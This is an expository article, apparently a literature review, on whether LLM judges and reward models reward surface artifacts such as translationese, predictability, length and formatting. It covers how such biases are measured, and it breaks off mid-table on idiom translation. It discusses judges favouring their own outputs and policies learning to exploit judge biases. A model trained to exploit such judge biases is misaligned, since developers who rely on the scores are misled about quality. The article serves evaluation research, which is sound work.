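# Do AI judges reward translationese and other surface artifacts of generated text?

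## How model judges work, what translationese is, and how a bias is measured

A model judge is a large language model that grades text. Developers use judges to find out which of two systems gives better answers, and to train other models by steering them towards answers that the judge scores highly. In both roles the judge replaces human readers, who are slow and expensive. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that experts grade well but cannot read millions of answers, while automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE can process that many but do badly on stories or instructions. These metrics mostly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, and a good story or set of instructions may share few words with the reference.

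Researchers disagree about how far model judges score a text on its meaning, because a text has many other properties that could affect the score. It may sound translated, use very predictable words, be long or full of headings, or resemble the judge's own writing. A judge that rewards any of these will rank systems wrongly, and a model trained on its scores will learn to produce those properties.

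### Three ways of asking for a verdict

Gu and colleagues write judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is the context around it (usually a prompt with instructions), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the verdict. The verdict is generated text, and it depends on C as well as on x. Small changes to the prompt can change the verdict, which Gu and colleagues list among the method's reliability problems.

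The simplest form of judging is scoring, in which the judge takes one text and returns a number, for example from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. Some prompts require separate scores for accuracy or coherence before the overall score.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The prompt may force a choice, allow a tie, or distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. The survey cites work in which pairwise verdicts agree with human verdicts more closely than scores do. This is plausible, since "better than this other answer" has a fixed meaning, unlike a 7 out of 10. A drawback is that the judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first.

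Ranking puts several answers in order, either by sorting their scores or by combining many pairwise verdicts. Five answers make ten pairs, and twenty comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. (Judges also answer yes/no and multiple-choice questions, such as whether an article supports a given sentence. Those forms matter less here.)

Judges also differ in how they were set up to grade. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model given grading instructions. It replies in words and can give reasons, and anyone with access to it can rewrite the instructions. Prompted judges do most of the grading in benchmarks and in comparisons between systems.

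A reward model is a judge that developers have trained to output a single number. They usually start from a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a score, and train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The usual training rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

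where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the marked pairs as well as they can. Nothing in the procedure tells the reward model what "better" means. It picks up whatever separates winners from losers in its data, and if the winners happen to be longer, length will do. The number then serves as the training signal for a policy, the model that learns to write text with a high reward.

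The two kinds overlap. Developers can turn a prompted judge's verdict into a number and train on it, and they can fine-tune a judge that still answers in words.

### One answer in two wordings

Suppose someone asks how to keep cut apples from going brown. One answer reads: "Rub lemon juice on the cut sides. The acid slows the browning." Another reads: "Great question! In order to prevent browning, it is important to apply lemon juice to the surfaces of the apple that you have cut, since the acid in the juice has the effect of slowing down the browning process."

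Both give the same advice for the same reason, but the second is more than three times as long, opens with a compliment and uses roundabout sentences. Such differences are surface artifacts, which are features of wording, length or layout that can change while the content stays the same.

Surface features can still be useful under this definition. Someone reading while cooking is better served by the first answer, and a human grader could fairly mark it higher. A judge is biased when it gives a surface feature more weight than its value to a reader justifies, or weighs it in the wrong direction. This makes bias harder to establish than it seems, as the measurements below show.

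### Translationese

Linguists studied the surface artifacts of translation long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Martin Gellerstam gave the word "translationese" its present sense in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats his classic example. English often puts an adjective before a general noun, as in "a silly thing happened". A translator can carry that over word for word as "en fånig sak hände", which Swedes will understand, but a Swede writing from scratch would more likely write "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). Translated Swedish therefore contains more of these noun phrases than original Swedish does.

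A translation can be faithful, grammatical and readable in every sentence and still have word frequencies that no native author would produce. *Labelled network subgraphs reveal stylistic subtleties in written texts* (2017) reports Gellerstam's conclusion that the main differences between original and translated Swedish had nothing to do with poor translation. Kunz and colleagues also warn against treating translationese as a general sign of low quality.

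The Swedish example shows interference, the mark of one particular source language. The translation scholar Mona Baker proposed in 1993 that there are also universals, features that turn up in translated text whatever the pair of languages, as *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) summarizes the idea. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, list four of them from Baker's later work:

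- simplification, a narrower vocabulary and plainer sentences;
- explicitation, spelling out what the source left implicit;
- normalization, a preference for conventional phrasing;
- levelling out, the tendency of translated texts to resemble one another more than original texts do.

Koppel and Ordan (2011) tested both ideas in *Translationese and Its Dialects*. They took speeches from the European Parliament, some originally in English and some translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish, and cut them into chunks of about 2,000 words. They described each chunk only by the frequencies of 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "therefore". This restriction matters because a classifier with access to content words could learn to associate mentions of Helsinki with Finnish speakers.

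Koppel and Ordan trained a simple statistical classifier that distinguished translated chunks of text from original ones with 96.7% accuracy, using only function words. Another classifier identified the source language with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Translation therefore leaves a general trace, and each source language leaves its own. The language-specific traces make it harder for a classifier trained on translations from one language to detect translations from another. Accuracy was 84.5% to 91.5% between Romance languages, but about 60% for most pairings with Finnish. When Koppel and Ordan kept only the twenty words that best marked translated or original English in general, accuracy rose above 80% even for Finnish.

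The words that distinguished the translations fit Baker's list fairly well. "Therefore" was almost twice as frequent in the translations and "moreover" more than four times as frequent, which looks like explicitation. "He" was less than half as frequent, perhaps because translators replace pronouns with nouns to be clear. In newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean, the connectives were again mostly over-represented, but the only pronouns that were clearly rarer were "he" and "his". A classifier trained on the speeches was only 64.8% accurate on the newspaper articles.

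### What machines add

Machine translation leaves its own traces, and the best documented is a loss of variety. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained three kinds of translation system on parliamentary debates and had each translate the source side of its own training data, the easiest test for such a system. The 1,000 most common words made up 79.8% of all words in the French training text, but between 81.8% and 83.0% in the systems' French translations. Words outside the 2,000 most common fell from 13.6% to between 10.9% and 11.8%. The same happened in Spanish and English.

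The likely mechanism is that systems overuse the most common translation of a word. If the training data translate a word one way in 60 cases and another way in 40, a system that always picks the likeliest option will use the first translation in all 100. Real systems do this to a lesser degree, because context shifts the odds. *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, 2019) had already suggested that systems lose rarer words by over-generalizing from dominant forms. The training text in the 2021 experiment included human translations as well as original speeches, so the loss it measured is in addition to any simplification by human translators.

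In direct comparisons with human translation, older studies mostly find that machine output has a poorer vocabulary. *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News* (Kong and Macken, 2025) also cites an exception from 2019, in which machine-translated news had a slightly richer vocabulary than the human version.

Language models have narrowed the gap in lexical diversity between machine translations and human writing, but classifiers can still easily recognize their translations. Kunz and colleagues compared Swedish translations of 600 lines of film and television subtitles by type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio was 35.0% for human translations, 34.8% for the language model GPT-5, and 33.0% for OPUS-MT, a small specialized system. In Chinese news, Kong and Macken found more lexical diversity in translations by language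 models than in those by dedicated translation systems. Their classifiers still separated original Chinese from either kind of translation with about 99% accuracy.

Vocabulary also varies with genre. Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, found that four models used rich vocabulary when translating literature into Dutch, but not when translating news or poetry. They caution that in any such comparison, a model can easily use more varied words than one human translator because it has learned from the writing of very many people. Over thousands of texts, it can still produce less variety than thousands of humans would.

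Judges mostly grade text that was never translated, but such text can still resemble a translation. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) asked two models to continue parliamentary statements directly in German, then ran the results through a classifier trained on human originals and human translations. It labelled 60.2% of the passages by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3 as translated. The Spanish figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The classifier flagged English output less often, and hardly at all in a check on cleaner data, so the effect is not just a general trait of machine-generated text. The models may work partly in English internally, or they may have learned from a great deal of translated text; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Greek and Pashto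 output sounded less translated than German and Spanish output, even though models are trained on far less text in those two languages.

Native readers noticed less of this than the classifier did. The German reader flagged none of the Gemini sentences and 37.5% of the Llama sentences, and the Spanish reader flagged 28.6% for each model. The test was small, with 60 sentences per language across all the conditions, and the readers were members of the research team. They also had a harder task, because they saw one sentence at a time while the classifier had passages of about 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). One of the classifier's strongest clues was the German word "auch" ("also"), which native authors use more often than translators do, and a reader can't detect that difference from a single sentence. The models had largely learned to avoid conspicuous markers,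 such as "äußerst" ("extremely"), but still produced the subtler ones.

Some recent work uses "translationese" in a narrower sense. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to wording so literal that it sounds unnatural to a native speaker, which professional translators mark as an error. An example is "gain more quality of life", from the German "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen", where English would have "improve the quality of life". A judge does little harm by failing to penalize a shortage of "auch", which is translationese only in the broader sense, but it grades wrongly if it prefers "gain more quality of life" to the idiomatic phrase.

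### Perplexity

Several explanations of judges' behaviour turn on how predictable a text is, and the standard measure of that is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each next token. Perplexity is the inverse of the average of these probabilities, where the average is a geometric one:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(−1/T)

If a model gives the four words of "The water is boiling" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Replacing "boiling" with the unusual word "seething", at a probability of 1/128, lowers the product to 1/4,096 and doubles the perplexity to 8.

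Many papers report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average surprisal per token. In the example, that is 2 bits for the first sentence and 3 for the second. Low perplexity and low surprisal both mean the text is predictable.

Perplexity depends on the model and the context. A translated sentence that is surprising on its own may be predictable when the prompt includes its source. The small models that Kunz and colleagues tested favoured idiomatic Swedish over the literal version more often when the prompt left out the English source.

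Translationese can have low or high perplexity, depending on which traces of translation a text carries. Simplified and conventional wording should be easy to predict, which means low perplexity, but literal translation tends to raise it. Li and colleagues give a perplexity of 620.5 for "gain more quality of life" and 27.6 for "improve the quality of life". They also measured whole documents with Llama 3.1 8B, without the source text, and found that translations with more passages marked as translationese tended to have higher perplexity. The correlations were modest, at 0.34 for English to Chinese and 0.21 for German to English.

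### Measuring a bias

To show that a judge responds to surface features, an experimenter needs two texts that differ only in those features. Back-translation is an easy way to produce them. A machine translates a human text into another language and back, which rewords it but keeps roughly the same content. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark from such pairs. They keep the two texts within 5% of each other in length so that a preference for long answers cannot determine which one the judge picks.

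Back-translation preserves meaning only roughly. In one of the Chinese examples, an answer about the nutritional value of cooking oil, the human version calls oil an important source of fat, while the reworded version calls it the main source, which is a different claim. The new wording is also stiff and bookish, with literary words for "is" and "but", so it is not a good example of Baker's simplification. A judge choosing between these two texts could be responding to the claim or to the style, and one pair can't show which. Experimenters use hundreds of pairs partly in the hope that such differences even out, but they won't if back-translation damages meaning more often than it improves it.

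The next step is to put the question twice. In a position swap the judge sees the human text first and the machine text second, and then the same two texts in the opposite order. A judge with a habit of picking whatever comes first will contradict itself, and the experimenter can set those pairs aside. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs in this way:

| Winner with the human text first | Winner with the machine text first | Pairs |
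|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human text | 120 |
| Machine text | Machine text | 40 |
| Human text | Machine text | 30 |
| Machine text | Human text | 10 |

In the 30 pairs of the third row the judge chose the first position both times, and in the 10 pairs of the last row the second position. That leaves 160 consistent pairs. Zhang and colleagues define bias severity as the share of consistent pairs that the machine text wins:

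bias severity = (pairs the machine text wins in both orders) / (pairs the same text wins in both orders)

Here the severity is 40/160, or 0.25. A judge with no preference would score about 0.5. For example, if it chose at random each time, 200 pairs would give about 50 consistent wins for each side and 100 contradictions, and 50/100 is 0.5. A judge that always picked whichever text came first would have no consistent pairs, so its severity would be undefined.

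Severity leaves out the 40 pairs discarded because the judge contradicted itself. If the judge had been forced to choose, the machine text's share of all 200 pairs could have been anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40. Contradictions are probably most common where the two texts are close, so severity describes the clearer cases. With 160 consistent pairs, a measured 0.25 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.18 and 0.32, so a severity figure is much easier to interpret when the number of pairs is reported with it.

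Reward models are simpler to test because most of them score each text separately. The experimenter doesn't have to swap the order of the texts, and can either compare the two scores directly or count how often the machine text scores higher.

The meaning of a severity of 0.25 depends on which text the judge should have preferred, and the formula can't determine that. Zhang and colleagues treat the human text as the right choice in every pair, so their ideal is zero, and our judge was wrong in a quarter of its consistent verdicts. If the two texts were equally good, the ideal would be 0.5, and the same judge would be biased towards the human text, which it preferred in the other three quarters.

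Measuring a judge's bias requires a gold judgment, an estimate of each text's quality from outside the judge, usually from human readers who do not know which text is which. Suppose readers prefer the machine text in 10% of the pairs. A judge that prefers it in 25% favors it by 15 percentage points too much. If readers also prefer it in 25%, the judge shows no overall excess, but it may still prefer the machine text in different pairs than the readers do, so their choices have to be compared pair by pair.

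## Three views of what the judges are rewarding

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why a judge may pick machine-made text more often than readers do. The familiarity view is that judges reward text they can easily predict. The quality view is that the favoured text is usually better, and that much of the apparent bias comes from faulty measurement. The human-taste view is that judges learned their preferences from human ratings and from the texts in their training data.

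### The familiarity view

Developers train a language model first to predict text from a huge collection of documents, and then on examples of good dialogue. Both stages lower the model's perplexity on the kind of text used. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that this training affects grading. Text that still has high perplexity is probably of a kind that was rare in training, perhaps from a field where the model performs poorly, and the model scores it lower.

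Machine-made text has an advantage here because models write by choosing likely words. The text most predictable to a judge tends to be its own, so the familiarity view can explain self-preference without assuming that a judge can recognise its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) had linked self-preference to that ability. Wataoka and colleagues instead found that most of their judges favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, regardless of who wrote the answers.

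GPT-4 is a difficult case because it has broad knowledge of most fields but still showed the strongest self-preference of the eight models Wataoka and colleagues tested. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer begins by explaining that it can't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5's goes straight to the list. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when two answers are about equally good, a strong model favors the one that better fits the habits it acquired in training. This explanation broadens "familiar" to include how an answer handles a request as well as its wording. They could not check it against perplexity because they had no way to obtain perplexity for GPT-4.

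Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to translationese. Models learn mostly from English, and their internal representations of other languages may be arranged around it. Machine-translated text could lie closer to the English pattern than native text does and be easier to predict from an English version of the same content. An experiment that measures perplexity without the source would miss this.

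The argument is weakest where it infers that a model will approve of text because it can predict it. A model can assign a cliché a high probability and still rate it as unoriginal when prompted to judge originality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through training and found that the models' stories became more predictable, while their verdicts barely shifted towards predictable stories.

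### The quality view

Answering a question and grading an answer to it require much of the same knowledge, so the model that answers best may also be the best judge, and it may be right to rank itself first. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Strong models mostly favoured their own answers when those answers were correct. When their answers were wrong, strong models still preferred them more often than weak models did, though strong models gave fewer wrong answers.

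Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge may prefer even its own wrong answer for reasons unrelated to authorship. Experimenters find such cases by selecting questions that the judge itself got wrong, which are the ones it is worst equipped to grade. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, and the experimenter will record a harmful self-preference of 50%.

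As a control, they replace the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer that another model gave to the same question. If the judge chooses that one just as often, it was guessing or was misled by something both wrong answers share. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. This control removed most of the effect found in earlier experiments, but some remained.

A similar objection applies to layout, since a judge that rewards headings and lists may be favoring what helps readers. To address this, *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows people the same formatted and unformatted answers that the judges saw, and counts as bias only a systematic preference that the human readers do not share.

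It may also be wrong to assume, as studies of translated text often do, that the human version is better. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people rated the outputs of four models alongside the reference texts and gave the references the lowest overall scores. Still, the quality view can explain little in a back-translation experiment, because a machine that translates a text into another language and back may smooth a clumsy sentence but has no new information to add.

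### The human-taste view

People like familiar text too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects the psychological evidence. People come to like things simply because they have met them often, which is called the mere-exposure effect. Research on processing fluency finds that text seems truer and better written when it is easy to read. People also scrutinize information less when it fits what they already believe. Raters with these tendencies will give typical answers higher marks, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to do the same.

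*Verbalized Sampling* supports this with pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters still tended to score the more predictable answer as more helpful. This is good evidence that raters reward something besides correctness, but it could be clarity, which readers have good reason to want.

A judge can learn raters' preference for lists in the same way. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined training data behind several popular reward models and found that when only one of two answers contained a list, human raters had usually chosen that one.

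Judges also learn from texts that nobody rated. For many languages, developers translate English instruction data because they have no practical alternative, and Kunz and colleagues note that much of the text on the web is also translated. A judge trained on such material has learned from examples of good answers that contain translationese. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this strengthens the preference for machine-translated text, but they add that the cause is hard to trace because developers' training data are so mixed and poorly documented.

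A judge trained on human ratings should agree with people, because it learns what they like. A judge that learns from translated text may instead prefer the wording that translators and translation systems produce, which native readers may dislike. These preferences would match only where readers don't notice the difference between translated and original text. Wein (2023), in *Human Raters Cannot Distinguish English Translations from Original English Texts*, found that raters couldn't tell them apart in English, but English readers would probably notice "gain more quality of life".

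### One equation for all three

The views are easier to compare when written as claims about one quantity:

score = quality + b × artifact + noise

The artifact is a number that describes a surface feature, such as the length of an answer, its predictability, or whether it is machine-made (1) or human (0). The coefficient b is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of the artifact, beyond what the artifact is worth to a reader. Each judge has a separate b for each artifact.

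Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use an equation of this kind for self-preference and combine it with the formula that turns score differences into probabilities. Suppose a judge's own answer is half a point better than a rival's, and the judge adds another half point because the answer is its own. With a total lead of one point, the judge picks its own answer with probability 0.73. Without the bias, it would do so with probability 0.62. The bias adds 11 percentage points, but you can't work that out from the 0.73 alone, because an unbiased judge comparing answers a full point apart would give the same figure. The paper therefore subtracts the win rate given by a gold judgment from the judge's.

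The same half point matters much less when one answer is clearly better. With a quality lead of three points, it raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.97. Surface artifacts change the verdict mainly when two answers are close in quality, so a judge will look more biased in an experiment whose pairs are closely matched.

A plain correlation between an artifact and a judge's scores doesn't give b either. It mixes b with the tendency of quality to rise or fall with the artifact:

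observed slope = b + change in quality per unit of artifact

Say a judge adds 0.3 points for each doubling of length. In a dataset where answers get 0.4 points better with each doubling, its scores will rise by 0.7 per doubling. In a dataset of padded answers, which get 0.4 points worse with each doubling, its scores will fall by 0.1. Real datasets differ this much. According to *JudgeProfile* (2026), always choosing the more verbose answer would match the reference labels 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

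Using human scores to measure quality is also complicated because a judge may give higher scores than people do in general. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) therefore stretches and shifts the human scores in its version of the equation to fit each judge's scale. It then tests for extra points that the judge gives only to its own answers, or only to those from its model family.

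If the familiarity view is right, b is positive for predictability. Other artifacts should matter only by making a text more predictable, so a judge should not prefer its own answers to equally predictable ones. If the quality view is right, b is close to zero for every artifact once the experimenter has measured quality properly.

The human-taste view requires a matching equation for people, with a coefficient h in place of b, and predicts that b equals h. Experimenters can test this only with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on what people like, such as whether a program runs. If they use human preferences as the measure, it already includes h, and b captures only what the judge adds to h. The human-taste view then predicts a b of zero, just as the quality view does.

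The noise term can also mislead. If people choose the answer with a list in 65 of 100 otherwise equal pairs, a reward model that learns this preference perfectly will score lists 0.62 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65. But because its scores don't vary from one rater to the next, as human choices do, it will score the list higher in every pair, and a count of its winners will give 100 out of 100. The model will then seem to favor lists far more than people do, although b and h are the same.

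### Which views are compatible

The familiarity and quality views can both be largely right. Most of a judge's apparent preference may reflect better answers, and a smaller part may reflect a preference for predictable text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) report this pattern for family preference in *Who Judges Matters*. The usual measure mostly tracked how strong the candidate models were, but a preference remained after they corrected for this, and it shrank when they took predictability into account. This result rules out only the strict version of the quality view, in which no preference remains after correction.

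The familiarity and human-taste views are compatible if people like predictable text and judges learned that preference from them. The two views diverge if b is larger than h. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the human ratings were skewed and that the models relied on the skewed features more than people did, which suggests that judges can learn a human preference and exaggerate it.

The quality and human-taste views agree when people like a feature because it is useful, but conflict when a feature pleases people without helping them. If raters prefer padded answers and a judge learns the same preference, the judge's b equals h but is well above zero. The answer may also differ between artifacts, since a judge could treat lists fairly and still favour its own answers.

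### The disputed questions

The views lead to different expectations on five questions:

- If two texts have the same meaning and one sounds translated, which does the judge prefer? On the familiarity view it prefers whichever is more predictable, often the machine-made one. On the quality view it prefers the better-worded text. The human-taste view points to the readers' choice if the judge learned from ratings, and to the translated wording if it learned from translations.
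- Does a judge favour its own output over an equally good answer? The familiarity view implies that it does, and that it favours its relatives' output too. The other two views give no reason to expect this, unless the judge writes in a style that people happen to like.
- Does predictability explain the preferences? If it does, they should disappear between equally predictable texts. A judge that prefers the more surprising text is a problem for the familiarity view, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports such a case with short stories.
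- How far do length and format move a verdict when the content stays the same? They should matter as much as they help the reader on the quality view, and as much as they sway people on the human-taste view. The familiarity view predicts little effect from a longer or better-formatted answer that is no easier to predict.
- Do judges and people choose the same texts? The human-taste view predicts that they do, even where the people are wrong. On the quality view they should agree when the people are careful and know the subject. If the familiarity view is right, the widest disagreements should be over good writing that is unlike anything in the judge's training data.

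## Whether judges prefer translated-sounding text when the meaning is the same

Machine translation researchers encountered a version of this problem before language models were used as judges. Metrics such as BLEU compare a system's output with a reference, which is usually a human translation. Human translations contain translationese too, so a system that writes translationese will match the reference more often than one that writes like a native author, and will rank higher as if BLEU directly rewarded translated wording.

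Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found that typical reference translations have little variety and stay close to translationese. They asked linguists to paraphrase existing references, then scored English-to-German systems against the paraphrases. The new scores agreed better with human ratings of the same systems with every modern metric they used.

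Translationese can also enter a test through the source text. The organizers of a competition might have a German news article translated into English, then ask systems to translate it back into German. That English is probably simpler and closer to German than text originally written in English. *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) found that tests with and without such text could lead to different conclusions, and recommended leaving it out.

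Word-matching metrics still do badly on literature. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) cites a review of literary translation by language models. Seven studies in the review reported both metric scores and judgments by experts or readers, and the two broadly agreed in only one of them.

Many model judges work without a reference text, so any preference they show for translated wording must come from their training or the prompt. Researchers have tested for this preference using back-translated answers and idioms.

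### Back-translated answers

Zhang and colleagues compared human texts with back-translations of similar length in 30 languages, using the position swap described earlier. Ten of the languages have plentiful digital resources (such as Japanese and Finnish), ten have a moderate amount (such as Thai and Urdu) and ten have few (such as Zulu and Pashto). For each language, they took 200 items and back-translated the human text with NLLB-200-3.3B, an open translation system that covers about 200 languages.

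The first experiment used Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The judge saw a request to write a multiple-choice reading test, followed by two tests, each with a passage, a question, answer options and the number of the correct option. Zhang and colleagues then added Aya, a collection of open questions with written answers, and XL-Sum, which pairs news articles with short summaries.

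They built two kinds of pair from these texts. In equal-meaning pairs, both texts are supposed to be correct and differ only in wording. In added-error pairs, the machine version also contains a small factual or logical error, which tests whether the judge puts correctness above style.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges systematically favour machine-translated text, above all in low-resource languages. Their language-by-language tables cover the added-error pairs. With an uncorrected model from the Qwen3 family as the judge, the average bias severity (the share of consistent verdicts that went to the machine text) was as follows:

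| Dataset | High-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |

All of these averages are well below 0.5, which means the judge chose human text more often than machine text. Even in the worst case, Aya's low-resource languages, it chose the human text in 73% of its consistent verdicts.

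A judge should never prefer the translated-sounding text here, because the human text is correct and the other text contains a mistake. The severity is therefore the judge's error rate. The judge may make these errors because its preference for translated wording outweighs the mistake, or because it doesn't detect the mistake.

The printed examples point to the second explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe the added-error texts as edited back-translations, but only one of their three examples, a reading test with the wrong answer marked as correct, is back-translated. In the Aya example, an answer about cooking oil, the supposed machine text repeats the human answer word for word until the last clause, which advises promoting fat intake instead of avoiding too much fat. The XL-Sum example is a human-written summary of a Brazilian meat scandal with the facts altered. In the altered version,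 companies have "just begun" to sell unsafe meat instead of having sold it for years, and other countries have relaxed their restrictions instead of halting imports.

The cooking-oil and meat-scandal pairs contain no translated wording for a judge to prefer. A judge that picks the wrong text has missed the error. If many of the other pairs were made the same way, the table mostly measures how well the judge catches errors.

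Careless or incompetent reading would also explain why the severity rises in low-resource languages. Suppose a judge spots the error in a share k of the pairs and chooses the correct text in both orders, and on the remaining pairs it flips a coin each time. Half of the coin-flip pairs then drop out as contradictory, and the rest split evenly between the two texts. This gives

severity = ((1 − k)/4) / (k + (1 − k)/2) = (1 − k) / (2(1 + k))

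A judge that spots 70% of the errors has a severity of about 0.09, which matches Aya's for high-resource languages, and spotting only 30% raises it to about 0.27, which matches Aya's for low-resource languages. The highest severity in the paper's tables is 0.472, for Yoruba, which a judge would reach by spotting 3% of the errors and guessing on the rest.

The figures can be explained without a preference for translated text. They don't rule one out, though, since a judge that spots more errors but leans towards machine wording when unsure could have the same severity. A severity clearly above 0.5 would have been much stronger evidence of a preference, because guessing can't produce it.

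The tier averages also hide a lot of variation. On Aya, the judge did better in two low-resource languages, Nepali (0.111) and Telugu (0.138), than in high-resource Vietnamese (0.173). In Amharic, severity was 0.376 on Aya but only 0.122 on Belebele. The language is the same, so the difference must come from the texts or the errors the experimenters added. A wrong answer number in a reading test is perhaps easier to catch than a changed clause in a free answer. Training the same model on ordinary grading data barely changed the low-resource averages, which came to 0.266 on Aya, 0.117 on Belebele and 0.168 on XL-Sum.

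There is less evidence on plain back-translations, where the two texts are supposed to mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge in their opening experiment, and they describe the bias as minimal in high-resource languages and much stronger in low-resource ones. A judge that reads Japanese well but guesses in Zulu would also produce that pattern, as long as the severity stays below 0.5.

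Even a high severity would be hard to interpret because back-translation can shift the meaning. In the equal-meaning version of the meat-scandal summary, the human text has "some" countries and organizations no longer buying Brazilian meat, while the machine text has "many". Back-translation can also make the wording worse. The back-translated reading test replaces the normal Chinese word for "first class" with an odd one that a native reader would notice at once. On the quality view, a competent judge should choose the human text here, and judges mostly seem to.

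The human texts in the comparison are also a problem, because many are themselves translations. Belebele contains the same passages in 122 language variants, most of them translated from English by human translators. Zhang and colleagues describe their references as either human-authored or "high-quality translated". In Zulu, then, the judge compares a human translation with a machine's rewording of it, and both may sound translated. The result doesn't show how the judge would treat something that a Zulu speaker wrote from scratch.

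Judges have the information they would need to prefer translated-sounding text. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal representations of a fine-tuned judge, and it distinguished human from machine-translated text with 82.4% accuracy. They also found that the judge's choices correlated with closeness to English and with predictability, and they propose these as the causes.

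A fairly simple experiment could test whether judges favor translated wording or just miss mistakes. Researchers would insert the same mistake into the human text and the back-translation, then count how often each faulty text beats the correct original. If the faulty back-translation won more often, wording would be the likely reason. Roytburg and colleagues used the same logic to study self-preference when they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Without such a control, the benchmark is good evidence that judges grade less reliably in languages they handle poorly, but weak evidence that they prefer translated text.

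### Literal translations of idioms

Bad translations are easier to identify with idioms. "That name doesn't ring a bell" translates word for word into Spanish as "Ese nombre no toca una campana", which means that the name doesn't ring a physical bell. A Spanish speaker would say "Ese nombre no me suena". A judge that scores the word-for-word version higher has a literality bias.

Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, collected 163 triplets, each with an English sentence, a literal translation and an idiomatic one. The translations are in Spanish (38), French (20), and Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish (15 each). They kept an idiom only if the target language had a recognized equivalent that differed from the literal rendering. For example, the French equivalent of "when pigs fly" is "when hens grow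 teeth".

They then tested 21 systems on quality estimation, which means scoring a translation against its source text without a reference translation. Eleven were conventional metrics from the COMET and MetricX families, which are language models of up to 13 billion parameters trained to predict human ratings of translations. The other ten were general-purpose models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-4 and OLMo-3 families, prompted to give a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). The prompt did not mention idioms.

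The main measure is a preference ratio:

preference ratio = mean score of the literal translations / mean score of the idiomatic translations

The ratio is a judge's average score for the literal versions divided by its average score for the idiomatic versions, so anything above 1 is a literality bias. For example, if a judge gives the literal versions 80 points on average and the idiomatic versions 40, the ratio is 2. MetricX scores count errors, so the ratio is inverted for those metrics. The table shows selected results, with reasoning switched on for the Qwen and Gemma models.

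| System | Spanish | Greek | Chinese | Languages with a ratio above 1, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 1.093 | 1.449 | 1.065 | 9 |
| MetricX-23 XXL | 1.206 | 1.316 | 0.877 | 8 |
| MetricX-24 XL | 0.834 | 0.847 | 0.654 | 0 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.374 | 0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.151 | 1.991 | 0.953 | 8 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.985 | 1.603 | 0.727 | 7 |
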